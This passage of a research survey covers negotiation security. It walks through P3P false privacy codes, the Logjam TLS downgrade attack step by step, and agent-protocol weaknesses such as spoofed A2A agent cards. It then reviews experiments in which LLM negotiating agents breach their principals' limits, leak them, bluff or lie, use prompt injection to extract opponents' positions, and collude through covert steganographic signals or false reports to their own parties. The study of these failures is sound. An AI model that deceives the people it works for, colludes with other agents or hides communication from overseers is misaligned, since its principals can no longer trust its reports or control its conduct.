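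A stricter filter would have caught that policy, but it would have missed another that a blog post recommended as able to survive any privacy setting, because that one contained no error the software could detect. This second policy appeared on 4,360 sites. Leon and colleagues read 30 websites that used it. They could find no written privacy policy on 15 of them, 5 had one that did not mention cookies, and the other 10 had written policies that did not match their codes. Internet Explorer later offered strict validation of P3P, which ITPro Today's *Should I turn on Internet Explorer's 'Enable Strict P3P Validation' option?* describes as unchecked by default. If Microsoft had turned it on for everyone, administrators could have switched from malformed false policies to well-formed false ones, which Leon and colleagues also thought possible.

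TRUSTe, a company that awarded privacy seals to websites, had certified 3,417 sites at the time. Of these, 391 had compact policies, and 134 of those, also 34 per cent, contained errors. Certified sites were no more likely than others to have a correct policy, probably because TRUSTe did not review the codes when it awarded a seal.

The P3P specification required sites to make compact statements in good faith, and in 2002 regulators from several countries agreed that consumers could rely on a P3P policy as a binding statement. The US Federal Trade Commission had acted against companies with deceptive written policies and appeared to have authority over deceptive codes too. By 2010 it had never used that authority, so a site that used a false code benefited immediately and faced almost no risk of a penalty.

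P3P gradually fell out of use. W3C published the last version, *The Platform for Privacy Preferences 1.1 (P3P1.1) Specification* by Cranor, Dobbs and colleagues (2006), as a working group note and marked it as retired in 2018. Microsoft removed P3P from Windows 10. By then, according to npm's *P3P headers (no-p3p)*, the other popular browsers had either dropped it or never adopted it. Besides the problem of false codes, P3P was cumbersome to implement, according to ITPro Today.

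The episode shows that many parties will misstate security-related terms to an automated agent if the agent rewards the misstatement and nobody checks it. It is weaker evidence about bargaining, because the browser made no counter-offers and the sites did not have to guess at a hidden limit.

### How an outsider can weaken an honest negotiation

When a browser opens a secure connection to a website, it first negotiates the encryption with the site's server through Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind "https" addresses. The browser sends a list of the combinations of algorithms it supports, and the server selects one. In a common type of key exchange called Diffie-Hellman, the server then sends some numbers, digitally signed to prove that they are its own. The browser replies with its own number, and both machines derive the same secret key from the exchange. An eavesdropper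 can recover the key only by solving a mathematical problem whose difficulty depends on the size of a prime number that the server chose.

In the 1990s, US law restricted the export of strong encryption, so TLS included "export-grade" options with primes of at most 512 bits. The restrictions ended, but many servers continued to support these options for the sake of old software. Logjam, an attack that researchers disclosed in 2015, exploits this. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, describe how an intermediary on the network can carry it out:

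1. The browser offers only ordinary, strong options. The intermediary intercepts the list and replaces it with one that contains only an export-grade option.
2. The server selects that option, because the browser appears to support nothing better. It sends numbers based on a 512-bit prime and signs them.
3. The intermediary changes the name of the selected option back to an ordinary one and forwards the signed numbers unaltered. The signature is still valid, since it covers the numbers but not the name of the option.
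4. The browser takes the short prime to be the server's own choice for an ordinary connection, and continues.
5. Each machine sends a check value computed from all the messages it has seen. The two records differ, so these values should expose the tampering. But they also depend on the secret key, which the intermediary can now work out, so it forges the value that the browser expects.

The researchers did a week of computation in advance for each prime to make the last step fast enough. After that, breaking a single connection took about 70 seconds. Among the popular sites that supported the export-grade option, 92 per cent used one of two primes, so an attacker could reuse the same computation on nearly all of them. In March 2015 the researchers scanned the million most-visited domains and found that 8.4 per cent of those with secure connections were open to the attack. Among all secure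 servers with certificates that browsers trust, the share was 3.4 per cent. These figures count vulnerable sites, whether or not anyone had attacked them.

Both parties to a Logjam connection state their capabilities truthfully, and neither seeks weak encryption. The false statements come from an outsider who impersonates each party to the other, whereas in P3P the false statement came from a party to the negotiation.

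### What it means to resist a downgrade

TLS's check against tampering failed because it relied on a key that the tampering had already weakened. *Downgrade Resilience in Key-Exchange Protocols* (Bhargavan, Brzuska and colleagues, 2016) defines what a sound protocol must achieve. Let c₁ and c₂ be the two machines' configurations, which specify the options each machine supports and its order of preference. Let Nego(c₁, c₂) be the option the machines would choose if nobody interfered. An attacker has downgraded a connection if the machines complete it with any option other than Nego(c₁, c₂). A protocol is downgrade-secure for a given set of configurations if an attacker has only a negligible chance of doing this.

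A protocol that meets this definition can safely support some weak options. A server can keep an old algorithm for old clients, and two modern machines that would both have chosen something better will never end up using it. This guarantee holds only if each signing key belongs to the machine it is supposed to identify and some part of the protocol, such as its signatures, is strong. If both machines allow an option that is entirely broken, no cryptographic method can stop an attacker from forcing them to use it.

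Few of the protocols that Bhargavan and colleagues examined met the definition in general. SSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines, met it when both sides signed the messages that determine the outcome. Versions of TLS up to 1.2 did not, and neither did IKE, the protocol for encrypted tunnels. Careful configuration could prevent the attacks on IKE, but the standard allowed them.

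The most thorough of the three main repairs is to authenticate the whole exchange with a key that does not depend on its outcome. In TLS 1.3, the server signs the full record of the negotiation, including the browser's original list, with its long-term key. An intermediary who shortens the list would have to forge that signature, and breaking a weak prime doesn't help with that.

In the draft of TLS 1.3 that Bhargavan and colleagues analysed, an attacker could still push both machines back to an older version with weaker signatures, even though the exchange was authenticated. Some browsers had made this easy by retrying failed connections with an older version, so an attacker only had to disrupt the first attempt. The second repair is therefore to signal a fallback. A browser can mark its second attempt as a retry, and a server that supports a newer version then refuses it. The researchers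 and the TLS working group also added a signal from the server to the browser. The server includes its highest supported version in a random number, which even older versions of TLS sign when they use this kind of key exchange. The browser breaks off the connection if it receives an old version together with evidence that the server supports a newer one.

The third repair is to remove the weak options. Adrian and colleagues advised server operators to disable export-grade encryption and use primes of at least 2,048 bits. They also recommended that browsers reject primes smaller than 1,024 bits, and browser makers did raise their minimums. These minimums need revision as attackers improve. The paper estimates that special hardware costing about $13 million could do the preparatory work for attacking one 1,024-bit prime per year, which is well within a government's budget. TLS 1.3, published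 in 2018, defines no prime below 2,048 bits for this exchange.

### Where authentication stops helping

Suppose the hospital and the laboratory use a downgrade-secure protocol, and the laboratory's server supports both strong and weak encryption. The laboratory prefers weak encryption because it is cheaper to run, so its agent reports that the server supports nothing else. Call the hospital's configuration c₁, the laboratory's true configuration c₂, and its reported configuration c₂′. The agents settle on Nego(c₁, c₂′), which is weak. This does not count as a downgrade under the definition, which treats c₂′ as the laboratory's chosen configuration and so requires only that the outcome match Nego(c₁, c₂′).

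A fixed minimum, by contrast, does not depend on who caused the bad outcome. If the hospital refuses any connection below a certain strength, it will do so whether an outsider or the laboratory's lie weakened the connection.

| What goes wrong | Authenticating the whole exchange | A fixed minimum |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider removes strong options from an offer | exposes the change | rules out a result below the minimum |
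| A party denies supporting a strong option | does not help | rules out a result below the minimum |
| A party makes a promise it does not keep | proves who made the promise | helps only if the other party can enforce the term itself |

The last row shows why P3P was harder to protect than TLS. The browser could not check what a company later did with a cookie's data. A rule that accepted only sites promising never to telephone users would have led more sites to make that promise. Internet Explorer did have one minimum that no false code could defeat, a setting that blocked all cookies, but it also blocked the harmless ones that websites need to work.

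An enforceable minimum limits how weak the protection can become, but the parties can still gain by misstating their requirements above that level. If the hospital accepts anything from 128-bit encryption upwards and would prefer 256, the laboratory can still push it down to 128 by lying. The minimum also does not restrain a party that exaggerates its own restrictions, as the hospital does when it claims a limit of 14 months for the scans. An outsider can also use the minimum to cause a refusal by removing every acceptable option from an offer, so that the parties lose the connection, though not their data.

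### Protocols between AI agents

AI agents now have their own negotiation protocols, and some of the same weaknesses have reappeared. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), introduced in 2024, connects agents to tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents pass tasks and messages to one another. In A2A, each agent publishes an "agent card" that lists its capabilities and the security methods it supports, much as a browser lists its algorithms.

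The clearest account of a downgrade is a scenario in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) involving the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which agents use to make purchases. A shopping agent looks for a merchant, and an attacker answers first with an unverified agent card. The card's address for the payment protocol differs from the genuine one by a single character. If the agent compares addresses loosely, it connects to the attacker's system, which supports AP2 version 0.1 but not 0.2. The older version lacks defences against replaying a transaction or moving it into another context. Every later signature check succeeds because the switch happened before there was anything to sign.

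As in Logjam, the signatures cover too little of the negotiation, and the fix is similar. An agent that accepts only an exact match with a stored address would reject the card. The scenario shows how the attack would work against an agent that accepts looser matches, but not how many such agents are in use.

False statements by the agents themselves are a separate weakness. Maloyan and Namiot (2026) found that MCP has no means of attesting capabilities, so a server can claim any permissions. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports that A2A version 1.0 addresses impersonation through signed agent cards, but *AgentRFC* (2026), a study of security in five agent protocols, reports that signing is optional. Even a signed card may list false capabilities. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* also notes that its authors knew of no work that checks the content of agents' negotiations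 over A2A or MCP.

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes using MCP to supply agents with security policies and legal constraints, and A2A to carry their negotiations. It also requires the policies to be signed, because the MCP specification does not. An organisation that used MCP this way without requiring signatures would need another way to ensure that its agent received the policy it had written.

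MCP is also going through the kind of transition that made version downgrades possible in TLS. A major revision was due on 28 July 2026, with some older functions to be phased out over 12 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *New MCP specification kills old risks but opens fresh attack surfaces* (2026). SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes the revision as moving important security duties from the protocol to developers and platform operators. Those who support both old and new functions will have to stop attackers from forcing their agents back to the old ones. Nobody appears to have published a scan of MCP or A2A systems like the one that measured exposure to Logjam, so the number of agents open to such an attack is unknown.

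## Do AI agents misstate requirements, or break the ones they are given?

So far the false reports have come from people, such as website administrators who published false codes or an attacker on a network. An agent built on a language model writes its own messages, so it can make a false statement that nobody prepared for it. It can also fail the party it works for. Suppose the hospital tells such an agent that its limit for the scans is 24 months and that it wants the shortest period it can get. The agent can then fail in three ways:

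- Deception: it tells the laboratory that the hospital can accept at most 14 months.
- Breach: it agrees to 30 months, which the hospital ruled out.
- Leak: it reveals that the hospital could accept 24 months, so the laboratory's agent has no reason to offer less.

Deception may benefit the hospital, but breaches and leaks harm it. Fixing one failure can make another worse. An agent that truthfully answers every question won't deceive the laboratory, but it will reveal the limit if the laboratory asks.

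Breaches are a new problem that comes with language models. A reconciliation algorithm like McDaniel and Prakash's searches only among policies that meet every stated requirement, so it cannot agree to 30 months. A language model receives the requirement as a sentence in its instructions, and models don't always follow their instructions.

Companies including Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate supplier deals (MIT Sloan, 2026). The experiments below concern prices, contracts, jobs and building projects. None has agents negotiating a security policy, so they are indirect evidence here.

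### Agreeing to what the party ruled out

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine language models buy and sell vehicles, electronics and real estate. Both agents saw the retail price, but only the seller saw the wholesale cost and only the buyer saw the budget. The seller's instructions forbade any price below cost, and the buyer's instructions stated three times that it must not exceed its budget. Every pair of models negotiated over 50 products at five budgets, from 20 per cent above the retail price to 20 per cent below the wholesale cost. At the lowest budget, no price could satisfy both agents' instructions, so they should have made no deal. Each model bought in 2,250 negotiations and sold in 2,250.

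| Model | As buyer, exceeded its budget | As seller, sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

These averages understate the problem because they include budgets at or above the retail price, which no buyer exceeded. At the three tighter budgets, the overspending rates work out at about 5 per cent for o4-mini and nearly 20 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. As a seller, o4-mini sold below cost only at the lowest budget level. A party needs its limit to hold when keeping it would mean losing a deal, and the agents tended to break limits in those cases.

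The model o3 was the strongest negotiator overall, yet it exceeded its budget far more often than GPT-4o-mini. Both models closed fewer deals than average. Zhu and colleagues found that better negotiators had fewer failures when all kinds were combined, but they compared only six models. GPT-4o was used to classify whether the buyer had accepted in each message, so a few of the recorded breaches may be classification errors.

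A 2024 test comes closer to the many terms of a security policy. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues had six agents negotiate over a project such as an airport. The agents had to settle five issues with three to five options each, for 720 possible deals. Each agent had secret scores for the options and a minimum total score that a deal had to give it. After 24 turns, the project's leader proposed a final deal, which succeeded if it met the minimums of at least five parties, including the leader and a funder with a veto. The researchers ran 20 games in each experiment and counted how often agents proposed deals below their own minimum and how often their public messages revealed secret scores.

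| Model | Proposals below the agent's own minimum | Messages that revealed secret scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.4% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 4% | 2% |
| Llama-2 70B | 11% | 22% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 11% | 12% |
| Gemini Pro | 13% | 6% |
| Llama-2 13B | 16% | 14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 19% | 25% |

The middle column counts proposals, which other agents could still reject, so it doesn't measure final agreements. These models are also long out of date. The table is mainly useful for showing that an agent can work against its own party without pressure from an opponent, by adding up its scores wrongly.

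Some newer experiments remove the least reliable models before they start. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one above) is a set of tests based on a business-school negotiation course. Screening began with 326 models, and one of the screening tests required a model to walk away reliably when no deal could suit both sides. Only 13 models reached the final evaluation, though some of the others were dropped for technical reasons or because they were near-duplicates. An organisation that picks a model without such a test may get one that accepts deals it should refuse.

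### When the other side has the better model

An agent can respect every limit and still get its party a poor deal because the opposing agent bargains better. Zhu and colleagues measured this with DeepSeek-R1, one of their strongest negotiators, on 39 cases that ended in a deal in every pairing they compared. The average discount from the retail price was 6.1 per cent when DeepSeek-R1 bargained with itself, 17.4 per cent when it bought from GPT-3.5, and 3.0 per cent when it sold to GPT-3.5.

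The seller's model affected the discount more than the buyer's did. Changing the seller's model against a GPT-3.5 buyer shifted the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points, while changing the buyer's model against a GPT-3.5 seller shifted it by only 2.6. In the running example, the hospital holds the resource, as a seller does, so it might lose more than the laboratory by using a cheaper agent.

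When several parties have to agree, one weak agent can make a deal less likely. In the airport game, groups of only GPT-4 agents reached a successful final deal 81 per cent of the time. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replaced just the leader with GPT-3.5, the rate fell to 50 per cent.

More recent results suggest that a party can partly make up for a weaker model with better software around it. One *PieArena* case was a job offer with several issues to settle, scored by the two sides' joint gain. Pairs of business students averaged 0.87. When the same model played both sides, GPT-5 scored 0.96 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.80. Adding software that tracked the other side's likely preferences and planned each round raised Opus 4.5 to 0.90 but barely changed GPT-5's score. Purpose-built statistical agents may be stronger opponents than language models. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and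 AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), 216 people and several frontier models gained similar amounts in total, while the statistical agents gained more by making aggressive proposals that others often rejected.

### Giving away the limit

Zhu and colleagues told their buyer agents not to reveal the budget unless they had to. Many revealed it anyway when the seller asked early in the conversation. Sellers then moved their offers towards that figure, even when it was above the retail price, and buyers accepted without objecting. The researchers give no count of the disclosures, but they did count purchases above the retail price. Buyers with generous budgets made most of these purchases. Every model made at least some of them except the two DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3.

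A generous limit can weaken an agent's bargaining even if the other side never learns the limit. Buyer agents with large budgets tended to accept the first price within budget, and the average discount differed by nearly 9 percentage points between the most and least generous budgets. Part of that gap may exist because a buyer with little money can only buy at a deep discount. Still, if a hospital tells its agent "at most 24 months", the agent may accept 22 too readily, even if it is also told to aim lower.

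A party may be able to guess what another party wants without a leak. Abdelnabi and colleagues asked GPT-4 agents, before any discussion, which options the other parties would prefer. Using only the background of the game, the agents were right 61 per cent of the time. A laboratory's agent could similarly guess that a hospital cares about encryption and early deletion. It would have more trouble guessing that the limit is 24 months rather than 20, so the exact limit is the most important detail to keep secret.

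An opponent can also extract the number deliberately. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited 253 people to an international competition to write instructions for negotiating agents, all of which ran on GPT-4o-mini. The agents met in about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a tenancy and a job. The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection to get opponents to disclose their bargaining positions. It embedded commands in its messages, and the opposing models followed them as if they came from their own party. Whenever an opponent later offered less than it had disclosed, the agent asked how it was supposed to accept that.

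This agent did not win the competition, because the ranking also counted how opposing agents rated the experience, and their ratings put it in the bottom 4 per cent. The agent with the best combined results prepared its position privately and had safeguards against extraction. It reached agreement in 81 per cent of its negotiations and still ranked in the 93rd percentile for the value it claimed. Vaccaro and colleagues do not say how often injection succeeded, and GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model. The result shows that the attack can benefit the agent that uses it, but not how vulnerable a current agent would be.

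### Bluffing by newer models

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, May 2026) tests whether agents bluff about their reservation price, meaning the highest price a buyer will pay or the lowest a seller will take. This is the closest equivalent in these games to the hospital's 24 months. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B each played both sides of 320 negotiations over everyday goods such as rice and soap. In some negotiations both agents knew both limits, in some only one did, and in the rest each knew only its own. The agents had six rounds, and in each round both sent a message and a price at the same time.

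GPT-5.2 then read the transcripts and rated honesty from 0 to 4, where 0 is an outright lie, 1 is misleading but technically true, and 2 is withholding information without lying. When one agent knew both limits and the other did not, the better-informed agent averaged between 1.01 and 1.26, depending on the model and the role. A Sonnet 4.6 seller whose lowest price was $1.29 offered the goods at $1.95 and called that fair. An Opus 4.7 seller went further and claimed a minimum about a dollar above its real one.

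Outright lies like the Opus seller's were rare. Much of the misleading behaviour therefore doesn't quite count as misstatement, which requires a false report. Opus 4.7 had the lowest average honesty rating, at 1.11, while the two GPT models and Qwen had about 1.36. These ratings came from one of the five models being tested. Since each model bargained only with itself, we can't tell from the experiment whether less honest models would have beaten more honest ones.

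Bluffing did not help in this experiment. Agents that knew both limits got only 28 to 42 per cent of the available gain, and their less informed opponents got nearly all the rest. According to Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the uninformed agents opened with ambitious prices and the informed agents conceded towards them. Learning the opponent's position was very profitable in the earlier MIT competition, but the agent that extracted positions there had instructions for using them, while the models in this experiment mostly failed to exploit what they knew. A leaked limit is probably most dangerous when somebody has prepared the opposing agent to use it.

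Other studies also find bluffing, but at very different rates. *PieArena* reports lie rates of about 40 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, 34 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 32 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with single digits or low double digits for xAI's models. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (August 2026) examines supply contracts in which only the buyer knows whether it is a high or a low type. A high-type buyer can get better terms by posing as a low type. The average rate of posing per negotiation was 13.8 per cent for high-type buyers and 1.3 per cent for low-type buyers, who had little reason to pose. When buyers made the opening offer, they mostly revealed their type, because high types asked for 78 units on average and low types for 42. The studies measure deception differently, so these figures can't be used to rank the models or the settings.

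Training for profit made the problem worse. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward that depended only on its share of the gain. Training the seller moved prices in its favour by 35 to 47 per cent of the available gain, and its honesty rating fell by up to 0.72 points. In one version, the seller's hard bargaining pushed the average price above the untrained buyer's own limit, causing the buyer to breach it. The trained agents' messages stayed bland, but their offers went past the opponent's limit, so a filter that looked only for deceptive wording might miss much of the harm. When the researchers trained both sides together, the agents closed fewer deals and the total gain fell by up to 14 per cent of what was available.

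*EvoEmo* (2025) reports a similar drift in seller agents that a program had optimised for price. The agents began pressuring buyers and telling small lies, such as that another buyer was interested.

### Initiative, instruction or error

If the hospital's agent falsely claims a limit of 14 months, the laboratory can't tell from the message whether the agent made up the claim, the hospital ordered it, or the agent misread its instructions. The remedy depends on which happened.

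Some agents lie because they are instructed to. In their airport game, Abdelnabi and colleagues told some "greedy" agents to maximise their own score while still aiming for a deal, and told others to sabotage the negotiation. The saboteur's instructions in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* permitted "any negotiation tactic or deception".

| Instructions, with GPT-4 in every role | Games with a successful final deal |
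|---|---|
| All agents told to compromise | 81% |
| Two parties that benefit from the project told to be greedy | 65% |
| One party that wants restrictions told to be greedy | 57% |
| The leader told to be greedy | 27% |
| All agents told to be greedy | 26% |
| One saboteur, free to choose its victim | 63% |
| One saboteur with a named victim | 58% |

With 20 games per row, the gap between 81 and 63 per cent is about four games and could be partly chance. The greedy leader has a much larger effect, clearly because it writes the final proposal. When a saboteur made proposals that most of the other agents disliked, they often stayed with the majority. A saboteur with a named victim did better, especially when its demands matched what the leader and the funder wanted, and the victim ended up with a lower score. A party that wants to deceive can pick a model that obeys it, so a more honest model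 would not solve this problem. The other parties need ways to check the deceiving party's claims, and penalties that fall on that party.

Agents also seem to lie without being told to. *Evolving Deception* (2026) compared bidding agents that had explicit permission to deceive with agents whose instructions did not mention deception. The deception rate was above 0.84 even without permission. With permission, the agents fabricated more (the measured density of fabrication for GPT-5 rose from 0.64 to 0.78), but they did not win more often. In longer exchanges, some strong models won 80 per cent of the time without permission and 66 per cent with it. A party that wants an honest agent evidently can't just leave deception out of the instructions. It has to ask for honesty, test whether the agent complies, and perhaps change the model.

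An agent that lies because it was trained for profit is neither following an order to lie nor acting entirely on its own initiative. Nobody at the hospital would have ordered a lie, but by rewarding only shorter periods, the hospital would have favoured agents that lie. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also warn that words like "lying" and "honesty" are metaphors here and don't imply that a model has intentions. The instructions and the training reward are better evidence of who is responsible than the model's apparent intentions.

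Unintentional errors need a different remedy. GPT-3.5 often proposed deals below its own minimum because it calculated badly, and an agent that misreads a retention rule could state the wrong limit. A stronger model or a simple calculation outside the model can fix such errors, but neither would stop a deliberate lie.

### From prices to security terms

A deletion date resembles a price in that it is a single number, the parties want to move it in opposite directions, and each has a private limit. The findings on bluffing and leaks therefore probably apply fairly well to deletion dates and similar terms, such as the length of an encryption key.

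These findings carry over less well to a whole policy. In the airport game an agent adds up its scores, so a high score on one issue can make up for a low one on another, and skilled negotiators look for such trades. But meeting one security requirement does not make up for breaking another. An agent used to trading might give up the ban on passing scans to third parties in return for a deletion date six months earlier, and count this as a success. A longer list of requirements also gives an agent more chances to make a mistake. If it respected each of ten requirements 98 per cent of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would respect all ten only 82 per cent of the time.

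Some requirements are legal duties. A buyer can accept that its agent overspent by $50, but a hospital cannot waive a data-protection law just because its agent found a compromise. Legal duties also give a deceptive agent more persuasive claims to make. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports that some models, most prominently o4-mini, invented claims about the alternatives they had if the talks failed. A model that can invent another offer could presumably invent a regulation and describe it convincingly. The laboratory can at least look up a regulation, which it cannot do for the hospital's private limit.

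The largest difference may be in when people notice a breach. In the price experiments, a program compared the final price with the budget as soon as the agents had agreed. A hospital whose agent left out the ban on third parties might learn of it only when the scans turned up at another company. Until then the agent would look successful, and the hospital might let it negotiate dozens of other agreements. The delay would also distort training. An organisation can reward an agent today for a signed agreement, but not for avoiding a leak two years later, and an agent rewarded for signed agreements has an incentive to concede requirements.

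### A test with security terms

An experiment on security policies could reuse much of this work. Two agents, one for a hospital and one for a laboratory, would negotiate a machine-readable policy with about ten terms, such as the deletion date, encryption, purpose, staff access and transfer to third parties. Each agent would receive a private list of requirements, some of which are legal duties with a citation, and a separate list of preferences. The researchers would know both agents' lists, so they could use policy reconciliation to compute every acceptable policy in advance. Some cases should have no acceptable policy, so that the right outcome is to walk away.

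The experiment would vary the agents' instructions and keep everything else the same. Some agents would be told nothing about honesty, some would be allowed to bluff, some would be told to be truthful while keeping their limits confidential, and some would be told only to get the best terms. Comparing these groups would help show whether agents misstate requirements on their own initiative or because of their instructions. Asking each agent to restate its requirements privately before the talks would identify cases where it had misread them. The experiment should also pair strong models with weak ones and include opponents that try prompt injection.

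A program could check most of the results without using a model as a judge. It would compare each claimed requirement with the private list, each final term with both parties' requirements, and each message with the confidential limits. It should also measure how much access the final policy grants beyond what the laboratory needs, because patients bear the risk of that extra access even when both parties are satisfied.

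Measuring how often rare breaches occur takes many runs. If the true breach rate were 2 per cent, the researchers would need about 750 negotiations in each condition to measure it to within one percentage point. If they ran only 20 negotiations and saw no breaches, the true rate could still be almost 14 per cent.

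## How can negotiating agents collude, and do they?

Two parties that lie separately can ruin a deal for each other. Intelligence agencies 1 and 3 would do this if both claimed to have nothing to share. They could avoid it by coordinating on the more moderate lie, in which each claims that it can share one source. Both would then gain at agency 2's expense. By the formula for the agencies' gains, neither liar could do better by changing its claim alone, whether to zero or to the truth, so they would have to coordinate only once.

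*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report written for the Australian government, uses "colluding" for a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without implying human-like intent. This section uses the word in the same way, because it is hard to establish what an agent built on a language model intends. The report also points out that when several organisations run agents under shared rules, none of them can control the whole system. A hospital can inspect and correct its own agent, but not two outside agents that are coordinating against it.

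### Who can collude against whom

Two parties' agents can collude against a third party, as when two laboratories both tell the hospital that their software cannot read encrypted files. The hospital might doubt one laboratory, but it will find the claim more convincing from two that appear independent.

Agents on opposite sides can also collude against their own parties. The hospital's agent might drop a ban on passing the scans to other companies, while the laboratory's agent drops its request for the patients' ages. Each then tells its own party that the other side refused the term. Both parties get a worse policy than they could have had and a false explanation that neither can easily check.

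An agent can collude with the mediator. In the earlier example, honest reports led to a period of 18 months. If the mediator secretly tells the laboratory that the hospital's limit is 24 months, the laboratory can safely claim to need 23 months, and the Nash rule then selects 23.5. The hospital's gain falls from 6 to 0.5. Without the leak, the same claim would have been risky, because a hospital with a limit of 20 months would have walked away. The hospital can check that 23.5 months is within its limit, but this does not reveal the leak.

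One party can also pose as several. Suppose the laboratory registers as k separate research groups, each with the laboratory's true requirement of 12 months. A rule that multiplies every participant's gain now maximises (x − 12)^k × (24 − x), which gives

x = (12 + 24k) / (k + 1) months.

The period is 18 months with one group, 20 with two, and 22 with five. Every group states a real requirement, so checking the requirements would find nothing wrong. The only false claim is that the groups are separate parties. Bargaining rules differ in how easily false identities can exploit them, but any rule that depends on the number of parties needs some way to tell who is behind each one.

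### Why opposing agents might settle too quickly

An agent's rewards may differ from its party's interests. Suppose the hospital values having the laboratory analyse the scans in a secure room at 10, handing over copies with a deletion date at 4, and no deal at 0. If its agent holds out for the room, there is an 80 per cent chance that the laboratory agrees; otherwise the talks fail. Holding out is worth 8 to the hospital on average, twice as much as settling for copies.

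If the agent's developer rewards it with one point for each signed agreement, whatever the terms, holding out earns the agent 0.8 points on average and settling earns 1. The agent does better by giving in. Mixed rewards can have the same effect. If the agent's reward is the hospital's gain plus a bonus b for signing, it benefits from holding out only when

0.8 × (10 + b) > 4 + b,

which means that b must be below 20. A small bonus does no harm in this example, but a large one makes the agent settle for the weaker protection.

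The laboratory's agent may have the same kind of reward. Both agents then benefit from any policy that both sides will sign, while their parties care about what it contains. A deadline or a cap on computing costs could have a similar effect. Settling early becomes collusion if the agents coordinate to do it and hide this from their parties, for instance by reporting refusals that never happened. Otherwise, each agent may just be responding to a bad incentive. This is an argument from incentives, and the experiments below do not test it. A direct test could reward some pairs of agents for signatures and others for the terms they obtain, then compare the resulting policies.

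Running the same model on both sides could make such coordination easier. Two copies of a model are likely to find the same compromise obvious, so they may settle on it without discussing it. Each can also estimate how the other will respond by considering how it would respond itself. Some evidence comes from a July 2026 incident, described below, in which agents at OpenAI secretly exchanged messages. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents often seemed to immediately understand messages that contained too little context to make sense on their own. It suggests that the agents may have shared context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

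However, agents that run on the same model do not necessarily share the same aims. In the price experiments by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, every model bargained with a copy of itself, and the better-informed copy still misled the other. The agents' instructions and rewards probably matter more than the model alone. A hospital and a laboratory could easily choose the same model without knowing it, and neither would learn this from the contract they negotiate.

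### Explicit agreement, tacit coordination and covert signals

Colluding agents can coordinate in several ways, which leave different evidence. One is an explicit agreement, in which they state the plan in plain words but hide the conversation from the other parties. For example, the two laboratories' agents might agree in a private channel to claim that neither can handle encrypted files. Anyone who later obtained the messages could read the plan.

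Agents can coordinate tacitly, without sending each other any message about a plan. For example, one laboratory's agent refuses encryption, and the other sees that the refusal worked and also refuses. Both keep refusing in later negotiations because each has learned that the other will too. The hospital sees only two refusals, which is also what it would see if both laboratories were honest and their software was too old to support encryption.

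Agents can use covert signals to coordinate through messages that other participants can read. They may hide a second message inside an ordinary-looking one, a technique called steganography. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) gives the example of two agents on a shared message board whose exchange looks harmless to an overseer while they secretly coordinate to deceive a user. Schroeder de Witt also warns that testing each agent in isolation cannot predict such behaviour.

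A covert signal can also be an ordinary hint that the sender could plausibly deny. Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026), in *Who Else Is In?*, describe when a hint works. Let E be the strength of the evidence that a message, read in its context, gives for a joint plan. The intended partner goes along with the plan if E reaches a threshold θ_C, and an observer punishes the sender if E reaches a higher threshold θ_D. Any message with

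θ_C ≤ E < θ_D

is clear enough for the partner to act on and too vague for the observer to punish. An observer may fail to react because it missed the hint, or because it understood the hint and thought the evidence too weak. Better detection would help only with the first problem.

### What the pricing studies showed

Most early work on collusion between programs concerned prices. As Kaushik and colleagues recount, Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that independent pricing programs can learn through repeated interaction to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. In 2024, Fish and colleagues extended this research to language models, and Motwani and colleagues examined secret collusion through steganography. Later studies have given agents private channels, tested whether tools let agents hide messages, and looked for signs of collusion inside the models.

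The pricing studies show that agents can collude without communicating and without a human planning it. These findings do not carry over directly to security terms. A price is one number that competitors can see and respond to repeatedly, whereas two organisations may negotiate a data-sharing policy privately and keep it for years. A party that never learns what terms its rival accepted cannot easily copy or punish the rival.

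Tacit coordination is more plausible where providers publish their terms, as they do in the car industry's data space. Providers' agents could monitor one another's offers and learn that no provider loses customers by promising less protection. A consumer that can only accept or reject the published terms would then be offered the same weak protection by every provider.

### Finding an accomplice in a public conversation

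Two dishonest agents may not know about each other. An agent that openly proposes a plot to an honest one risks being reported, so collusion may have to begin with a search for a partner. Kaushik and colleagues tested whether language models can find one while others are watching. They put three, five or seven agents in a simulated company chat about connecting a payment system. They told two of the agents, the "schemers", to find any fellow schemers, but did not tell them how many there were or who they might be. They told the other agents to do their work and flag anything suspicious.

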